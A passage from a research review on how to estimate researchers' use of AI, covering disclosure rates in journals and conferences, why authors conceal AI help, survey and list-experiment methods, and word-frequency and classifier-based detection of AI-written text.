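| Submitted to ICLR 2026 | *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* | 2025 | Disclosure statement | 64% |
| Sample submitted to ICLR 2027 | Leysen and colleagues | 2026 | Mandatory section | 159 of 160 |

Two of these studies cover *JAMA Network Open*, and their results differ widely because one counted declarations at submission and the other counted disclosures in published articles. Authors declared AI use in 4.1% of submitted manuscripts, but only 0.2% of published articles disclosed AI writing help. About half the published articles appeared before the journal began asking about AI use, and the submission form also covers uses other than writing. Those differences might explain a factor of four or five in the 20-fold gap. The rest of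 the gap suggests that most declarations never reached readers, or that the journal accepted papers with declarations less often.

Disclosure has also grown quickly, so a count from 2024 is a poor guide to 2026. In the JAMA Network journals, the rate rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025. In Fourie's working papers, it was 0.45% in the first half of 2023, 1.9% a year later, 6.2% in the first half of 2025, 11.4% in the first half of 2026 and 21.1% from July to October 2026. In that last period, arXiv papers, where disclosure is more common, grew to half the total, but the rate also rose in the institutional series alone, from 10.3% to 17.3%. More economists may have used AI, or more of those who used it may have disclosed it.

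Fourie's definition is also broader than He and Bu's. About four in five of the disclosures whose purpose he could classify mention coding, data work, analysis or similar tasks. Some of these also mention writing, but He and Bu would have discarded those that don't.

Making disclosure compulsory doesn't always produce high rates. BMJ authors had to disclose AI use in 2024, but only 5.7% did, although surveys cited by AlFayyad and colleagues found that 50% to 76% of researchers used AI. At ICLR, the disclosure rate rose from 64% to nearly 100% when the conference introduced its mandatory section. Growing use must account for some of that rise, but authors who use AI also can no longer stay silent without omitting a required section or writing something false.

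The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) also requires disclosure, and it has run a detector on its submissions. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* (Evanko and Di Natale) reports AI-generated text in 23% of the abstracts submitted in 2024. The detector flagged only 0.22% of abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, so false positives can't explain much of this. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes a report in *Nature* that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use to the AACR.

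For the first half of 2025, the AACR flagged the abstracts of 36% of 7,177 manuscripts, while authors disclosed AI use in 9% of all submissions. This 4-to-1 ratio is a tenth of He and Bu's, but it also divides one total by another without matching flagged manuscripts to disclosures. Evanko and Di Natale also found that editors were substantially more likely to reject a manuscript before peer review if it contained AI-generated text. AI use may therefore be less common in published papers than in submissions, apart from any difference in disclosure.

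A high count can also come from loose matching. In *Moving from disclosure to substance in AI transparency*, Zhan and Moore (2026) searched 10,000 biology preprints for mentions of AI tools and reported that 58% of those from 2025 disclosed AI use. But when they sorted the same preprints by level of detail, about 70% had no detectable disclosure, and only 2.2% named a tool and gave a purpose for it. A preprint that studies ChatGPT may name it even if its authors did not use it to produce the paper, and Zhan and Moore did not use human readings to check their false positive rate. Cokyasar counted mentions and disclosures separately in the engineering articles he studied. Since ChatGPT's release, 3.7% had mentioned a language model in the body, but only 1.7% had disclosed AI writing help.

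### What disclosure costs an author

Some authors stay silent because they don't think their use of AI needs disclosing, as the researchers who counted the JAMA submissions suggest in *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions—Reply*. The 109 computer scientists surveyed for *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* thought authors should usually disclose AI help with generating synthetic data, developing theory or proposing hypotheses, but rarely need to disclose help with editing or finding literature. Actual disclosure statements mention polishing text and editing code most often. These may be the most common uses, but authors are also comfortable admitting them.

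Other authors fear for their reputation, and experimental evidence supports that fear. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) found that observers consider someone less competent if they know that person uses AI, and Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people have less trust in those who disclose AI use. In their review of this research, Leysen and colleagues add that the penalty grows with the AI's share of the work, with readers rating AI-generated writing lower than AI-edited writing.

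Scientists reading abstracts may be more forgiving. Akpinar and colleagues (2026) showed machine-learning experts three versions of a paper's abstract, one written by people, one written by a model, and one written by people and edited by a model. Experts who knew which was which rated all three higher than did experts who had to guess, and they chose the edited version most often.

Leysen and colleagues used AI reviewers to test the AI-use statements that conferences now require. They took 150 submissions to ICLR 2027 and made up to nine versions of each, changing only the section on AI use. The stated AI use ranged from none, through help with writing, code and research, to an AI agent that planned and ran the experiments and an AI that did everything. Six AI models then filled in a review form for each version they were given, producing 23,652 reviews.

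When the statement disclosed AI help with writing, code or research, no model rated the papers significantly differently from the same papers with a statement of no AI use. All six models gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done all the work. Three also gave significantly lower ratings for the agent statement.

Leysen and colleagues simulated how this could affect an author at a conference where one AI reviewer accepts the top 27.4% of papers. They took papers accepted with a no-AI statement and switched them to the agent statement, one at a time. Where the penalty was statistically significant, the rejection rate for these papers was 8 to 18 percentage points higher than when they were reviewed again unchanged.

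The experiment used one wording for each level of AI use, so the models may have reacted partly to the phrasing. Human reviewers may also behave differently from the models. Leysen and colleagues know of no study that has varied only the AI statement and measured human reviewers' ratings, but authors can fear a penalty without such evidence.

*The Disclosure Tax*, an essay on the website of the mathematics department at Washington University in St. Louis, describes this fear among mathematicians. Its author has colleagues who use AI every day and recommend it, but hesitate to mention it in a paper. They worry about credit, because a reader who learns that AI helped with the execution may conclude that it supplied the ideas. They aren't worried that readers will think the proof is wrong, since anyone competent can check a proof whatever its origin.

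According to the essay, disclosure brings an author almost no reward, and a sceptical referee could hold it against them. If all mathematicians disclosed, it would be as unremarkable as citing a software package, so each has a reason to let others go first. The essay is one mathematician's account, not a survey, but it suggests that authors would be least willing to admit help with the strategy of a proof, the kind of help that matters most to an estimate of research uplift.

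He and Bu describe authors' reluctance to disclose AI use as a cautious approach, but not everyone accepts fear as an excuse. Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* quotes Alex Glynn, a specialist in research literacy at the University of Louisville, who calls nondisclosure "a lie" and compares it to hiding a conflict of interest. Glynn also wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing" because nobody can define its limits.

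### A model of the decision to disclose

Fourie turns the fear of lost reputation into a small model. A team has used AI, one of its authors operated the tool, and readers don't know which one. Each author's net payoff from disclosing, compared with staying silent, is

b − (s/n)(1 − r)

- *b* is what staying silent costs the author personally, for instance in guilt or in defying a journal's expectations.
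- *s* is the reputation an author would lose if readers were certain that this author had operated the AI.
- *n* is the number of authors.
- *r* is the probability, in readers' minds, that a paper with no AI statement used AI anyway.

If the team discloses, readers know that someone used AI and think each of the n authors is equally likely to have done it, so each author expects to lose s/n in reputation. If the team stays silent, readers still suspect AI use with probability r, so each author expects to lose rs/n. Disclosure therefore increases each author's expected reputational loss by (s/n)(1 − r) and spares the author b.

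Suppose b is 2, s is 10, and readers suspect half of all silent papers, so r is 0.5. A solo author's payoff from disclosing is 2 − 10 × 0.5 = −3, so she stays silent. On a paper with three authors, the payoff is 2 − (10/3) × 0.5 ≈ 0.3, so they disclose. If readers come to suspect 90% of silent papers, the solo author's payoff rises to 2 − 10 × 0.1 = 1, and she discloses too, because silence no longer protects her much. Disclosure can therefore rise because readers have become more suspicious, even if AI use hasn't increased.

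Fourie uses a single s for all kinds of AI use. If admitting to AI editing harms an author's reputation less than admitting to an AI-generated proof, the model also predicts which uses will go undisclosed. With s at 3 for editing, and b and r unchanged at 2 and 0.5, the solo author's payoff from disclosing is 2 − 3 × 0.5 = 0.5, so she discloses the editing but hides the AI's role in the proof. She could disclose that too if hiding it would make her feel much guiltier, which would raise b.

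The data don't support the model's main prediction about teams, that papers with more authors disclose more often because sharing the blame makes disclosure easier. In Fourie's raw data, solo papers disclose most often, and when he compares papers by the same economist, team size makes no detectable difference. AlFayyad and colleagues found that the BMJ submissions that disclosed AI use had slightly fewer authors, 8.4 on average against 8.9. Fourie points out that if every author has to agree to a disclosure, a larger team has more people who might object.

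He also tests whether authors decide on disclosure independently. If each author had a 5% chance of getting a disclosure into the paper, 5% of solo papers and about 19% of four-author papers would include one. The actual increase with team size is far smaller. Teams seem to decide together, so an author's silence on a joint paper may reflect a co-author's wishes.

### Who is missing from the record

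Authors who disclose AI use are not a random sample of those who use it. Fourie found that papers with a disclosure were about a tenth longer than the same economist's other papers and credited more research assistants. Economists may use AI more on larger projects, or disclose it more often on them. Counting papers would then understate how much AI speeds up research, because larger projects take longer, and counting pages could attribute to AI extra length that came from the size of the project.

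Three kinds of use are especially likely to be missing:

- **Routine editing.** Many authors think it too minor to mention, and some rules exempt it. It involves a large number of papers but probably adds little to uplift.
- **Code and data analysis, where journals ask mainly about the manuscript.** Only 15 of the 1,431 BMJ submissions that disclosed AI use mentioned writing code. At ICLR 2027, where authors had to go through a list of research tasks, 98 of 159 statements reported more than help with writing and similar tasks. Computer scientists do write more code than doctors, but a gap that large suggests that many medical authors left it out.
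- **Ideas, proofs and work by AI agents.** Here authors have the most reputation to lose. They can also disclose such use vaguely: some ICLR authors wrote only that AI had helped with "research development", and many whose AI ran experiments said that it had "assisted". An analyst who takes such a statement at face value records the author as a user but underestimates how much the AI did.

These differences matter to anyone who scales up disclosures to estimate total use. Suppose 100 papers disclose AI use, 90 for editing and ten for help with the research, and an analyst correctly assumes that one in ten users discloses. Multiplying by ten gives 900 papers with AI editing and 100 with research help. But if 12% of editing users and only 4% of research users disclose, the true numbers are 90/0.12 = 750 and 10/0.04 = 250. The total of 1,000 is right, but the analyst has missed 60% of the papers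 where AI helped with the research. If research users were more willing to disclose than editing users, as they may be in economics, the same calculation would overcount them.

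## Asking researchers about use they may conceal

Authors who don't disclose AI use in a paper may still admit it in an anonymous survey, where the answer can't hurt their reputation. Surveys can also cover the use of AI for coding, analysis and ideas, which authors often omit from disclosure statements. But people can only report what they remember and are willing to admit, and small changes in the question produce very different figures.

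### What researchers report when asked directly

*Nature* polled about 5,000 academics for an article published in May 2025. About 28% said they had used AI to edit their papers, and about 8% had used it to write a first draft, translate a paper or summarise other articles for their own, according to Gavi's *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing?* Library Learning Space (2025) reports that those who used AI to prepare manuscripts often said they hadn't disclosed it.

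Publishers have asked broader questions and found much more use. Wiley surveyed 2,430 researchers in August 2025 (*AI Adoption Jumps to 84 Among Researchers*). According to Nordmedia Network's *Wiley Releases Comprehensive AI Guidelines after Global Survey Findings*, 84% used AI for some aspect of their work, but only 62% used it for research or publication tasks. The other 22% presumably used it for work such as email or teaching.

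Springer Nature and TBI Communications surveyed 1,017 researchers in 2025. Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl (2026) report in *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge* that 69% used AI frequently or occasionally in their research or publishing. A third had never disclosed AI use when submitting or publishing, and 39% always did. Because that third is a share of all respondents, some of them may not have used AI and may have had nothing to disclose.

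Among the medical researchers, 70% said they always disclosed their AI use. That is hard to reconcile with the BMJ Group's journals, where authors disclosed AI use in 5.7% of submissions in 2024. If half of medical researchers use AI and 70% of those always disclose it, about 35% of submissions should include a disclosure. Either the respondents overstated how often they disclose, or they use AI on only about one paper in six. In Wiley's surveys, the share of researchers using AI for any aspect of their work rose from 57% in 2024 to 84% in 2025, which is not nearly enough growth to explain the difference.

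It would be better to ask researchers about use and disclosure together. For *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists about five phases of research, from generating ideas to writing. For each phase, respondents said whether they had used AI and disclosed it, used it without disclosing it, or not used it. The paper doesn't report their answers. Even if it did, they would be weak evidence about the whole field, because 70 of the 109 had at most three years of research experience and the sample came from professional networks and mailing lists. But the same question in a larger survey could distinguish undisclosed use of AI for editing from undisclosed use for analysis.

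Surveys of AI agent use disagree even more. Contaldi compared the growth in each field's papers with one of them, *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?* (Yang, 2026), which appears to be a count of accounts, not a questionnaire. It covers scientists whose profiles on GitHub, a site for sharing code, are linked to their ORCID, a researcher's identification number. About 2.1% of them had used the coding agent Claude Code by February 2026, with rates of up to 3.4% among economists and social scientists.

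Mathematicians without a GitHub profile aren't in this count, and asking a chatbot for a proof doesn't count as use. The low rate among mathematicians therefore doesn't show that they use AI less than economists do. The mismatch Contaldi found between adoption and output may come from how Yang measured adoption.

Anthropic surveyed quantitative social scientists in late February and March 2026, and 39% of the economists used coding agents, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds men use AI coding agents more*. That is more than ten times the highest rate Yang found at almost the same time, partly because Anthropic asked about coding agents in general, while Yang counted users of one product. Anthropic also recruited people for a study that offered them Claude accounts, which may have attracted researchers curious about AI, though they resembled an earlier sample that received a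 more general invitation.

### How the wording changes the answer

In Anthropic's whole sample, 81% had tried a chatbot but only 20% used a coding agent, so the share of social scientists counted as using AI depends on which tool they are asked about.

Even questions about the same task can produce different results. Elsevier surveyed about 3,200 researchers and found that 58% used AI and 61% mainly used it to find recent research, according to Cursor's *Elsevier reports*. The 61% must be a share of AI users, since it exceeds 58%, so it represents about 35% of all respondents. Springer Nature surveyed 3,825 researchers about searching for scientific content and found that only about 23% used AI for it, according to Kharkiv Polytechnic Institute's *Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Researchers from Springer Nature*.

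The period matters too. Suppose every researcher finishes five papers a year and uses AI on one paper in five, at random. Honest respondents would then give these answers:

| Question | Share answering yes |
|---|---|
| Did you use AI on any paper this year? | 67% |
| Did you use AI on your latest paper? | 20% |
| Did you use AI on a paper you finished in the last month? | about 8% |

An analyst who wants the share of papers that involved AI needs the 20%. If AI adds 30% to output where people use it, the overall gain is 6% (0.2 × 30%). Using the 67% instead gives a gain of 20%, more than three times the correct figure. Comparing people who answered yes to the first question with those who answered no understates what AI does for a paper, because those who answered yes wrote most of their papers without AI.

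### Who would admit it

A survey can reveal undisclosed use only if people who left it out of their papers will admit it when asked. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)*, distinguish not volunteering AI use from hiding it even if asked. In an experiment with 300 users of language models, 40% intended not to mention AI help with a general information search, and 16% intended to hide it even if asked. For five other kinds of task, including academic writing, the figures were 72% and 54%.

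People may be more honest in an anonymous survey than with a teacher or employer. In a separate survey by Zhang and colleagues, 112 of 180 users reported that they had used a language model secretly. Nature's *More than half of researchers now use AI for peer review* describes a survey of about 1,600 academics in 111 countries, in which more than half said they had used AI while peer reviewing, often against guidance. Such admissions give a rough lower limit on use, but they don't show how many other respondents lied.

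### Asking about other people

Surveys can reduce concealment by asking people about their peers, whose reputations they have less reason to protect. For *Underreporting of AI use* (2026), Ling, Kale and Imas surveyed 338 students at the University of Chicago. About 60% said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did. According to Imas in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), the most common answer for their own use was zero to one day a week, while the median answer for their peers was four to five days.

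The respondents and their peers belong to the same population, so the two figures should roughly agree if everyone is honest and well informed. Ling, Kale and Imas then asked other undergraduates to explain the gap. According to the University of Chicago's summary, students mostly cited shame and fear of seeming unable to do the work. Imas concludes that the true figure is much closer to 90% than to 60%.

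The gap could also arise because students overestimate how much their peers use AI. The Hechinger Report notes that students have long overestimated how many of their peers drink heavily or use drugs. AI use is conspicuous on campus, where students talk about ChatGPT and see it open on other people's laptops. One respondent thought a small group of heavy users made everyone else believe most students relied on AI. The second group's explanations show that shame is a plausible explanation, but those students could not know how many people in the first survey had lied.

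The wording could produce a gap even if nobody lied or misjudged their peers. In The Hechinger Report's account, 90% of students believed that the *average student* used AI. If 60% of students use AI, the typical student uses it, and every respondent could truthfully say so. The 90% would then be the share of respondents who think AI use is typical, not an estimate of how many students use it. Asking "How many of your ten closest colleagues used AI in their latest paper?" would avoid this problem.

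Peer questions might work better for scientists who write papers together, because they often know what their co-authors did. However, several respondents may report the same enthusiastic colleague, and no one will report a colleague who hides AI use well. Imas also notes that people may exaggerate their own use in workplaces that encourage AI. Direct surveys would then overestimate prevalence.

### Hiding individual answers

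Other methods let people answer truthfully without revealing anything about themselves. In *randomized response*, each person privately tosses a coin. On heads they say yes whatever the truth is, and on tails they answer honestly, so nobody can tell why a particular person said yes. If 65% say yes, about 50 percentage points come from people who tossed heads. The other 15 come from the half who answered honestly, so the estimated prevalence is 15/50 = 30%.

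Imas thinks this works less well when people don't want to admit the behaviour even to themselves. Respondents must also understand and trust the procedure. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of research on dishonest survey answers, warns that methods for reducing such dishonesty can confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive.

A *list experiment* needs no coin. The researcher randomly divides people into two groups and gives both a list of harmless statements, such as "I attended a conference this year". One group's list also includes the sensitive statement, for instance "I used AI in my latest paper without disclosing it". People report only how many statements are true of them. The estimated prevalence is:

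mean count with the sensitive statement − mean count without it

If the means are 2.35 and 1.90, the estimate is 0.45, or 45%. The method is imprecise because the harmless statements add random variation. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.063, so the 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points. A direct question to the same 1,000 people would have a margin of about 3 points. The list method would require about 16 times as many people to achieve the same margin.

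The subtraction works only if the sensitive statement doesn't change how people answer the harmless ones. The list must also protect people's privacy, because someone for whom every statement is true reveals the sensitive behaviour by reporting the maximum, and may lie to avoid that. Researchers therefore include at least one harmless statement that is true of few people and one that is true of most.

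### Two list experiments with different results

*Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) reports a May 2023 survey of 1,386 undergraduates at a Vietnamese university. When asked directly, 9.6% said they had cheated on an assignment or test with ChatGPT. In the list experiment, the mean count was 2.058 with the statement about cheating and 1.821 without it, so an estimated 23.7% had cheated. That is about 2.5 times the direct figure, though Nguyen and Goto describe it as almost three times.

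The difference is barely statistically significant. The list estimate has a standard error of 6.8 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 37%. The results for smaller groups are even less reliable. The list estimate of the share who had cheated was about 33% for women in their later years of study and about −10% for women in their first two years, which is impossible.

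The students were much more open about future cheating. When asked directly, 22.5% said they intended to cheat with ChatGPT, almost the same as the list estimate of 21.6%. A student could fail a course for past cheating, and the university could expel repeat offenders. The students also received the survey through their own schools' internal systems, which may have made them more reluctant to confess.

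In July 2026, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, surveyed 2,500 people who take part in paid studies through the website Prolific. They asked 504 of them directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a Prolific study, and 11.3% said yes. The other 1,996 answered two lists, and the researchers added the statement about AI to one of them at random. This *double-list* design makes better use of a sample than a single list does, because each person helps to estimate both the mean with the statement and the mean without it.

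The double-list estimate was 14.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.7% to 18.7%. It didn't differ significantly from the direct answer, so there was no clear evidence that people had concealed AI use, though a gap of up to about eight points would still fit the data. But participants had less to fear from admitting it than the Vietnamese students did. The statement mentioned help rather than cheating, and studies almost always paid for AI-assisted answers, even when their instructions prohibited AI.

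Sehgal and colleagues also examined the ChatGPT histories of 408 other Prolific participants who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched the chats to 712,930 study submissions. Of these participants, 68.4% had used ChatGPT for help with at least one submission, but they had used it for only 1% of all submissions.

About 63% of the people in the survey also used ChatGPT weekly. If they behaved like the 408, at least 43% of everyone surveyed had used it on a study (0.63 × 0.684), which is three times the list estimate. The 43% could be too high if the 408 used AI more than other weekly users, or if the language model that classified the chats made mistakes, since one mistake among a person's many submissions could make a non-user count as a user. But the list estimate may also be too low, because many people may have forgotten asking ChatGPT a question during one study among hundreds. A list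 experiment can make people more willing to answer honestly, but it doesn't correct for forgetting.

### A list experiment for scientists

Neither list experiment studied working scientists. *Academics and Generative AI* (Yamamoto Ravenor, 2025) used indirect questions with 214 academics, but included only people who already used AI, so the answers don't show how many academics use it.

A single-list experiment with a standard deviation of 1 would need about 3,070 scientists per group for a margin of error of 5 points. The total of 6,140 is more than *Nature* polled. Sehgal and colleagues achieved a slightly smaller margin with 1,996 people because they used two lists and chose harmless statements that added little variation. An equally efficient design would need about 2,000 scientists, or about 10,000 for separate estimates in five fields. If one in ten replied, researchers would have to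 invite 100,000 scientists to get those five estimates. Adding a group that answers the direct question would require still more.

The sensitive statement could be "AI did part of the analysis, coding or proofs for my latest paper, and the paper doesn't say so". This would measure undisclosed substantive assistance without counting editing or use on earlier papers. But if the true share were 10%, a margin of 5 points would leave a range from 5% to 15%.

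An analyst could estimate how many hidden users were in the comparison group but couldn't move them out of it, because even a precise result wouldn't identify them.

### What honest answers can't provide

A scientist who answers honestly can still be wrong about whether a joint paper involved AI, because they may not know what their coauthors did. Suppose every paper has four authors, each with an independent 30% chance of using AI on it. At least one author will then use AI on 76% of papers (1 − 0.7⁴). If authors know only about their own use, 30% of them will say that their latest paper involved AI, and the survey will greatly underestimate the share of papers that did.

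Surveys are even less reliable for measuring time saved. Knowledgespeak reports that 85% of researchers in Wiley's survey said AI had improved their efficiency, but that figure doesn't show by how much. Researchers who estimate the saving can believe AI sped them up when it slowed them down, as METR's programmers did.

Contaldi estimates the speedup for his own paper in unusual detail. His AI agent took about 3.75 hours to get from his first question to a complete draft, and he thinks a conventional analysis would have taken at least a working week. If that week is 40 hours, the draft was almost 11 times as fast. But he timed only the AI version, and he dated the paper five days after his first question, so checking and revision may have taken much longer than the draft.

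He also wrote the paper as an experiment in using an AI agent, and might not have written it otherwise. His estimate could be accurate for this paper and still greatly overstate how much AI speeds up his research as a whole.

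## Estimating how much of the literature AI helped to write

Analysts can also look for AI use in the text of papers, because language models tend to use different words from most researchers. Some analysts count words that suddenly became more common. Others estimate the mix of human and AI text that would produce the observed word frequencies, or train a classifier to score each document. All of these methods measure AI's effect on wording, which is weak evidence about its role in the research.

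### Counting surplus words

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) compared how often words appeared in abstracts with the frequencies predicted from earlier years. Epidemiologists measured each country's excess deaths during the Covid-19 pandemic in the same way. The study used 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers.

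For each word, they calculated the share *p* of each year's abstracts that contained it. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so they used the shares for 2021 and 2022 to predict the share for 2024:

q = p₂₀₂₂ + 2 × max(p₂₀₂₂ − p₂₀₂₁, 0)

The formula extends a word's growth for two more years if the word was becoming more common, and holds it at its 2022 level if it was becoming rarer. Suppose 10% of abstracts contained a word in 2021 and 11% in 2022. The prediction for 2024 is 11 + 2 × 1 = 13%, so if 18% contained it, the surplus is five percentage points.

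The surplus for *potential* was 5.2 percentage points. *Delves* was much rarer but appeared 28 times as often as predicted. In the pandemic years, nearly all the surplus words were about the research topic, such as *respiratory*. In 2024, 379 of the 454 surplus words were style words, mostly verbs and adjectives, which a new research topic would not explain.

No single word appears in most AI text, so Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a group. For a group of 291 rarer words, the share of such abstracts was 13.6 percentage points higher than expected. For a separate group of ten common words, including *crucial*, *insights* and *within*, the surplus was 13.4 points. They averaged the two and concluded that AI had processed at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024.

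This estimate is a lower bound because some AI-edited abstracts contain none of the listed words, and others would have contained one anyway. Suppose AI edited 30% of abstracts, and a listed word appears in 80% of those and 40% of the rest. Then 52% of all abstracts contain one (0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 40%). Without AI, 40% would contain one, so the surplus is 12 percentage points, less than half the true 30%.

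The bound holds only if AI caused the whole surplus. Researchers may also have started using words like *crucial* in their own writing after reading them in AI text, which would make the estimate too high. Kobak and colleagues expect this effect to be small and slow. That assumption is safer for 2024 than for later years, when researchers had read much more AI text.

The lower bound was about 5% for papers from the UK and Australia, about 20% for those from China, South Korea and Taiwan, and 41% for Chinese papers on computation. Authors who aren't native English speakers may use AI more, or native speakers may use it as much but delete the words that sound unnatural. Kobak and colleagues suspect that the true figure for all biomedical papers is closer to their highest bounds, which are above 30%.

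### Fitting a blend of human and AI text

Liang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, estimated the whole share instead of a lower bound. They treated recent papers as a blend:

observed text = (1 − α) × human text + α × AI text

Here α (alpha) is the share of sentences that a language model substantially modified. They estimated it in four steps:

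1. Collect paragraphs that researchers wrote before ChatGPT.
2. Have a model summarise each paragraph as an outline, then write a new paragraph from the outline. This produces AI text with roughly the same content.
3. For each word, calculate what share of the human sentences and what share of the AI sentences contain it.
4. Find the value of α that makes the words in the recent papers most probable.

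If we used only one word, and it appeared in 1% of human sentences, 5% of AI sentences and 2% of sentences in recent papers, then α would be (2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 25%. Other words would give somewhat different values, so step 4 finds the value of α that best fits the whole vocabulary.

The estimate depends on whether the AI text from step 2 resembles what researchers produce with AI. If researchers edit the model's sentences and only 3% of the edited sentences contain the word, the same 2% corresponds to a true α of 50%, twice the method's estimate.

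Liang and colleagues tested the method on blends containing 0% to 25% AI text, and its estimates were always within 3.5 percentage points of the true share. They then applied it to 1.1 million papers and preprints from January 2020 to September 2024. In November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, α was 2.4% in computer science abstracts, probably all of it false positives. By September 2024 it was 22.5%, compared with 7.7% in mathematics. Having a model proofread human-written abstracts raised α by only about one percentage point, so the estimates mostly leave out light correction.

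### Scoring one document at a time

Unlike word frequencies, a trained classifier can be used to guess which papers used AI. It learns from texts labelled as human or AI, gives each new document a score, and flags those above a threshold. Pangram, the commercial detector that NeurIPS used on position papers, works this way. An analyst needs a label for each paper to compare the output of AI users and non-users.

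The share of AI texts a classifier misses depends on what the AI did. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram and a competitor, GPTZero, on 642 published abstracts and on versions rewritten by a model. Neither detector flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013–2015. When the model wrote a new abstract for one of these papers from the body of the article, Pangram missed 3% and GPTZero 16%. When the model only polished the existing abstract, Pangram missed 36% and GPTZero 62%. Rewriting can also defeat detectors.

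Among original abstracts from 2023–2025, Pangram flagged 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. Karr and colleagues found that abstracts with long and academic words tended to score higher, which might explain part of the gap. But Pangram flagged none of the 74 older theology abstracts, so greater AI use among theologians more likely explains most of it.

### Why published figures range from 12% to 57%

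Siler searched the full texts of 7.3 million articles from Elsevier, Frontiers, MDPI and PLoS for 228 words that had become much more common since 2022. He estimated that 57% of the articles published in 2025 showed signs of AI influence, up from 12% in 2023.

Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, estimated 12% for 2024, also from full texts. He searched a database covering all fields for articles with at least two of eight marker words, and compared the count with the number expected from the fastest growth seen before 2023. As a check, he ran the same calculation for articles containing *red*, *blue* or *yellow* and found a surplus of only 0.6%.

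*Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) applies the surplus-word approach to one branch of engineering. Its estimates are 15.3% for 2024 and 26.9% for 2025.

| Source | Estimate | Text | Period | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray | 12% | Full articles, all fields | 2024 | Surplus articles with at least two marker words |
| Kobak and colleagues | 13.5% | Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | Abstracts, as a lower bound |
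| Liang and colleagues | 22.5% | Computer science abstracts | September 2024 | Substantially modified sentences |
| *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* | 26.9% | Civil engineering abstracts | 2025 | Abstracts |
| Siler | 57% | Full articles from four publishers | 2025 | Articles with any sign of AI influence |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different years. The civil engineering estimate rose by three-quarters between 2024 and 2025, so a 2024 figure would be well below a 2025 one even with the same method.

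The unit being counted matters as much, as it did for He and Bu's 17%. If 100 articles have 200 sentences each and AI rewrote 40 sentences in each of 57 articles, then 57% of the articles contain AI text, but AI rewrote only about 11% of all the sentences.

Longer texts also give a marker word more chances to appear. When Gray searched only titles and abstracts for the same eight words, the surplus for 2024 fell from 12.2% to 1.4%. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) tracks the word *underscore* in the full text of biomedical papers. The share of papers containing it rose from about 3% in 2022 to nearly 30% in 2025. The word was more common in review articles than in research papers, perhaps partly because reviews are longer.

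A classifier, by contrast, can flag fewer full texts than abstracts. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) ran Pangram on the full texts of 430 computer science papers whose abstracts it had flagged, and it flagged only 58% of them. Authors may use AI to write the abstract and then write most of the paper themselves, and a classifier that judges the whole text can miss a few AI-written paragraphs. A search for marker words counts the paper even if AI wrote only one paragraph.

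The estimates also differ in what they count as AI assistance. Siler's 57% includes articles ranging from those whose wording AI slightly influenced to those it wrote almost entirely, while Liang and colleagues tried to exclude proofreading. Wolfrath and colleagues counted an article in *JAMA Network Open* only if their detector indicated that AI had probably written more than 10% of it. By that standard, 11.3% of the articles from March 2025 contained AI text.

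If AI raises output by 30% wherever authors use it, a prevalence of 57% implies an overall gain of 17%, and a prevalence of 13.5% implies 4%. The 17% figure is too high if many of the 57% got help only with wording, and the 4% figure leaves out users whose text contains no surplus words.

### When telltale words become rarer

In *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, Thelwall and Kousha (2026) tracked 80 words that may indicate LLM use in 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI. Most became much more common between 2022 and 2024. In 2025, 30 of the 80 became rarer, while others continued to become more common.

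| Word | Articles containing it in 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *delve* | 0.5% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| *intricate* | 1.7% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| *underscore* | 0.8% | 11.7% | 21.0% |
| *enhance* | 28.1% | 52.1% | 65.3% |

In the same articles, the surplus of *delve* over its 2021 level fell by more than 60% in a year, while the surplus of *underscore* nearly doubled. An analyst who used *delve* as the marker might conclude that researchers were giving up AI.

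Publicity probably explains some of the decline. In March and April 2024, several studies named the words that models overuse, and Gray describes research showing that the best-known ones started to decline in new preprints at about that time. Less famous ones kept spreading. Some authors may have wanted to hide their use of AI, and others may have decided that *delve* was bad style. Newer models may also use these words less.

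A fixed word list therefore tends to underestimate AI use in later years and can make growth look like decline. Fitting a blend has the same weakness if the AI sample comes from an old model. Analysts can update the list every year, but if they pick the fastest-spreading words, they may include some that spread for other reasons, which makes the estimate too high. Kobak and colleagues checked how large this error might be by applying their method to earlier years. From 2013 to 2019, no word had a surplus of more than one point, so ordinary changes in word choice can't explain a surplus as large as the one in 2024.

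### Correcting for a detector's errors

If an analyst knows how often a detector makes each kind of error, a standard formula from epidemiology, the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, converts the share of papers it flags into an estimate of prevalence. The flagged papers include the AI texts that the detector catches and the human texts that it wrongly flags:

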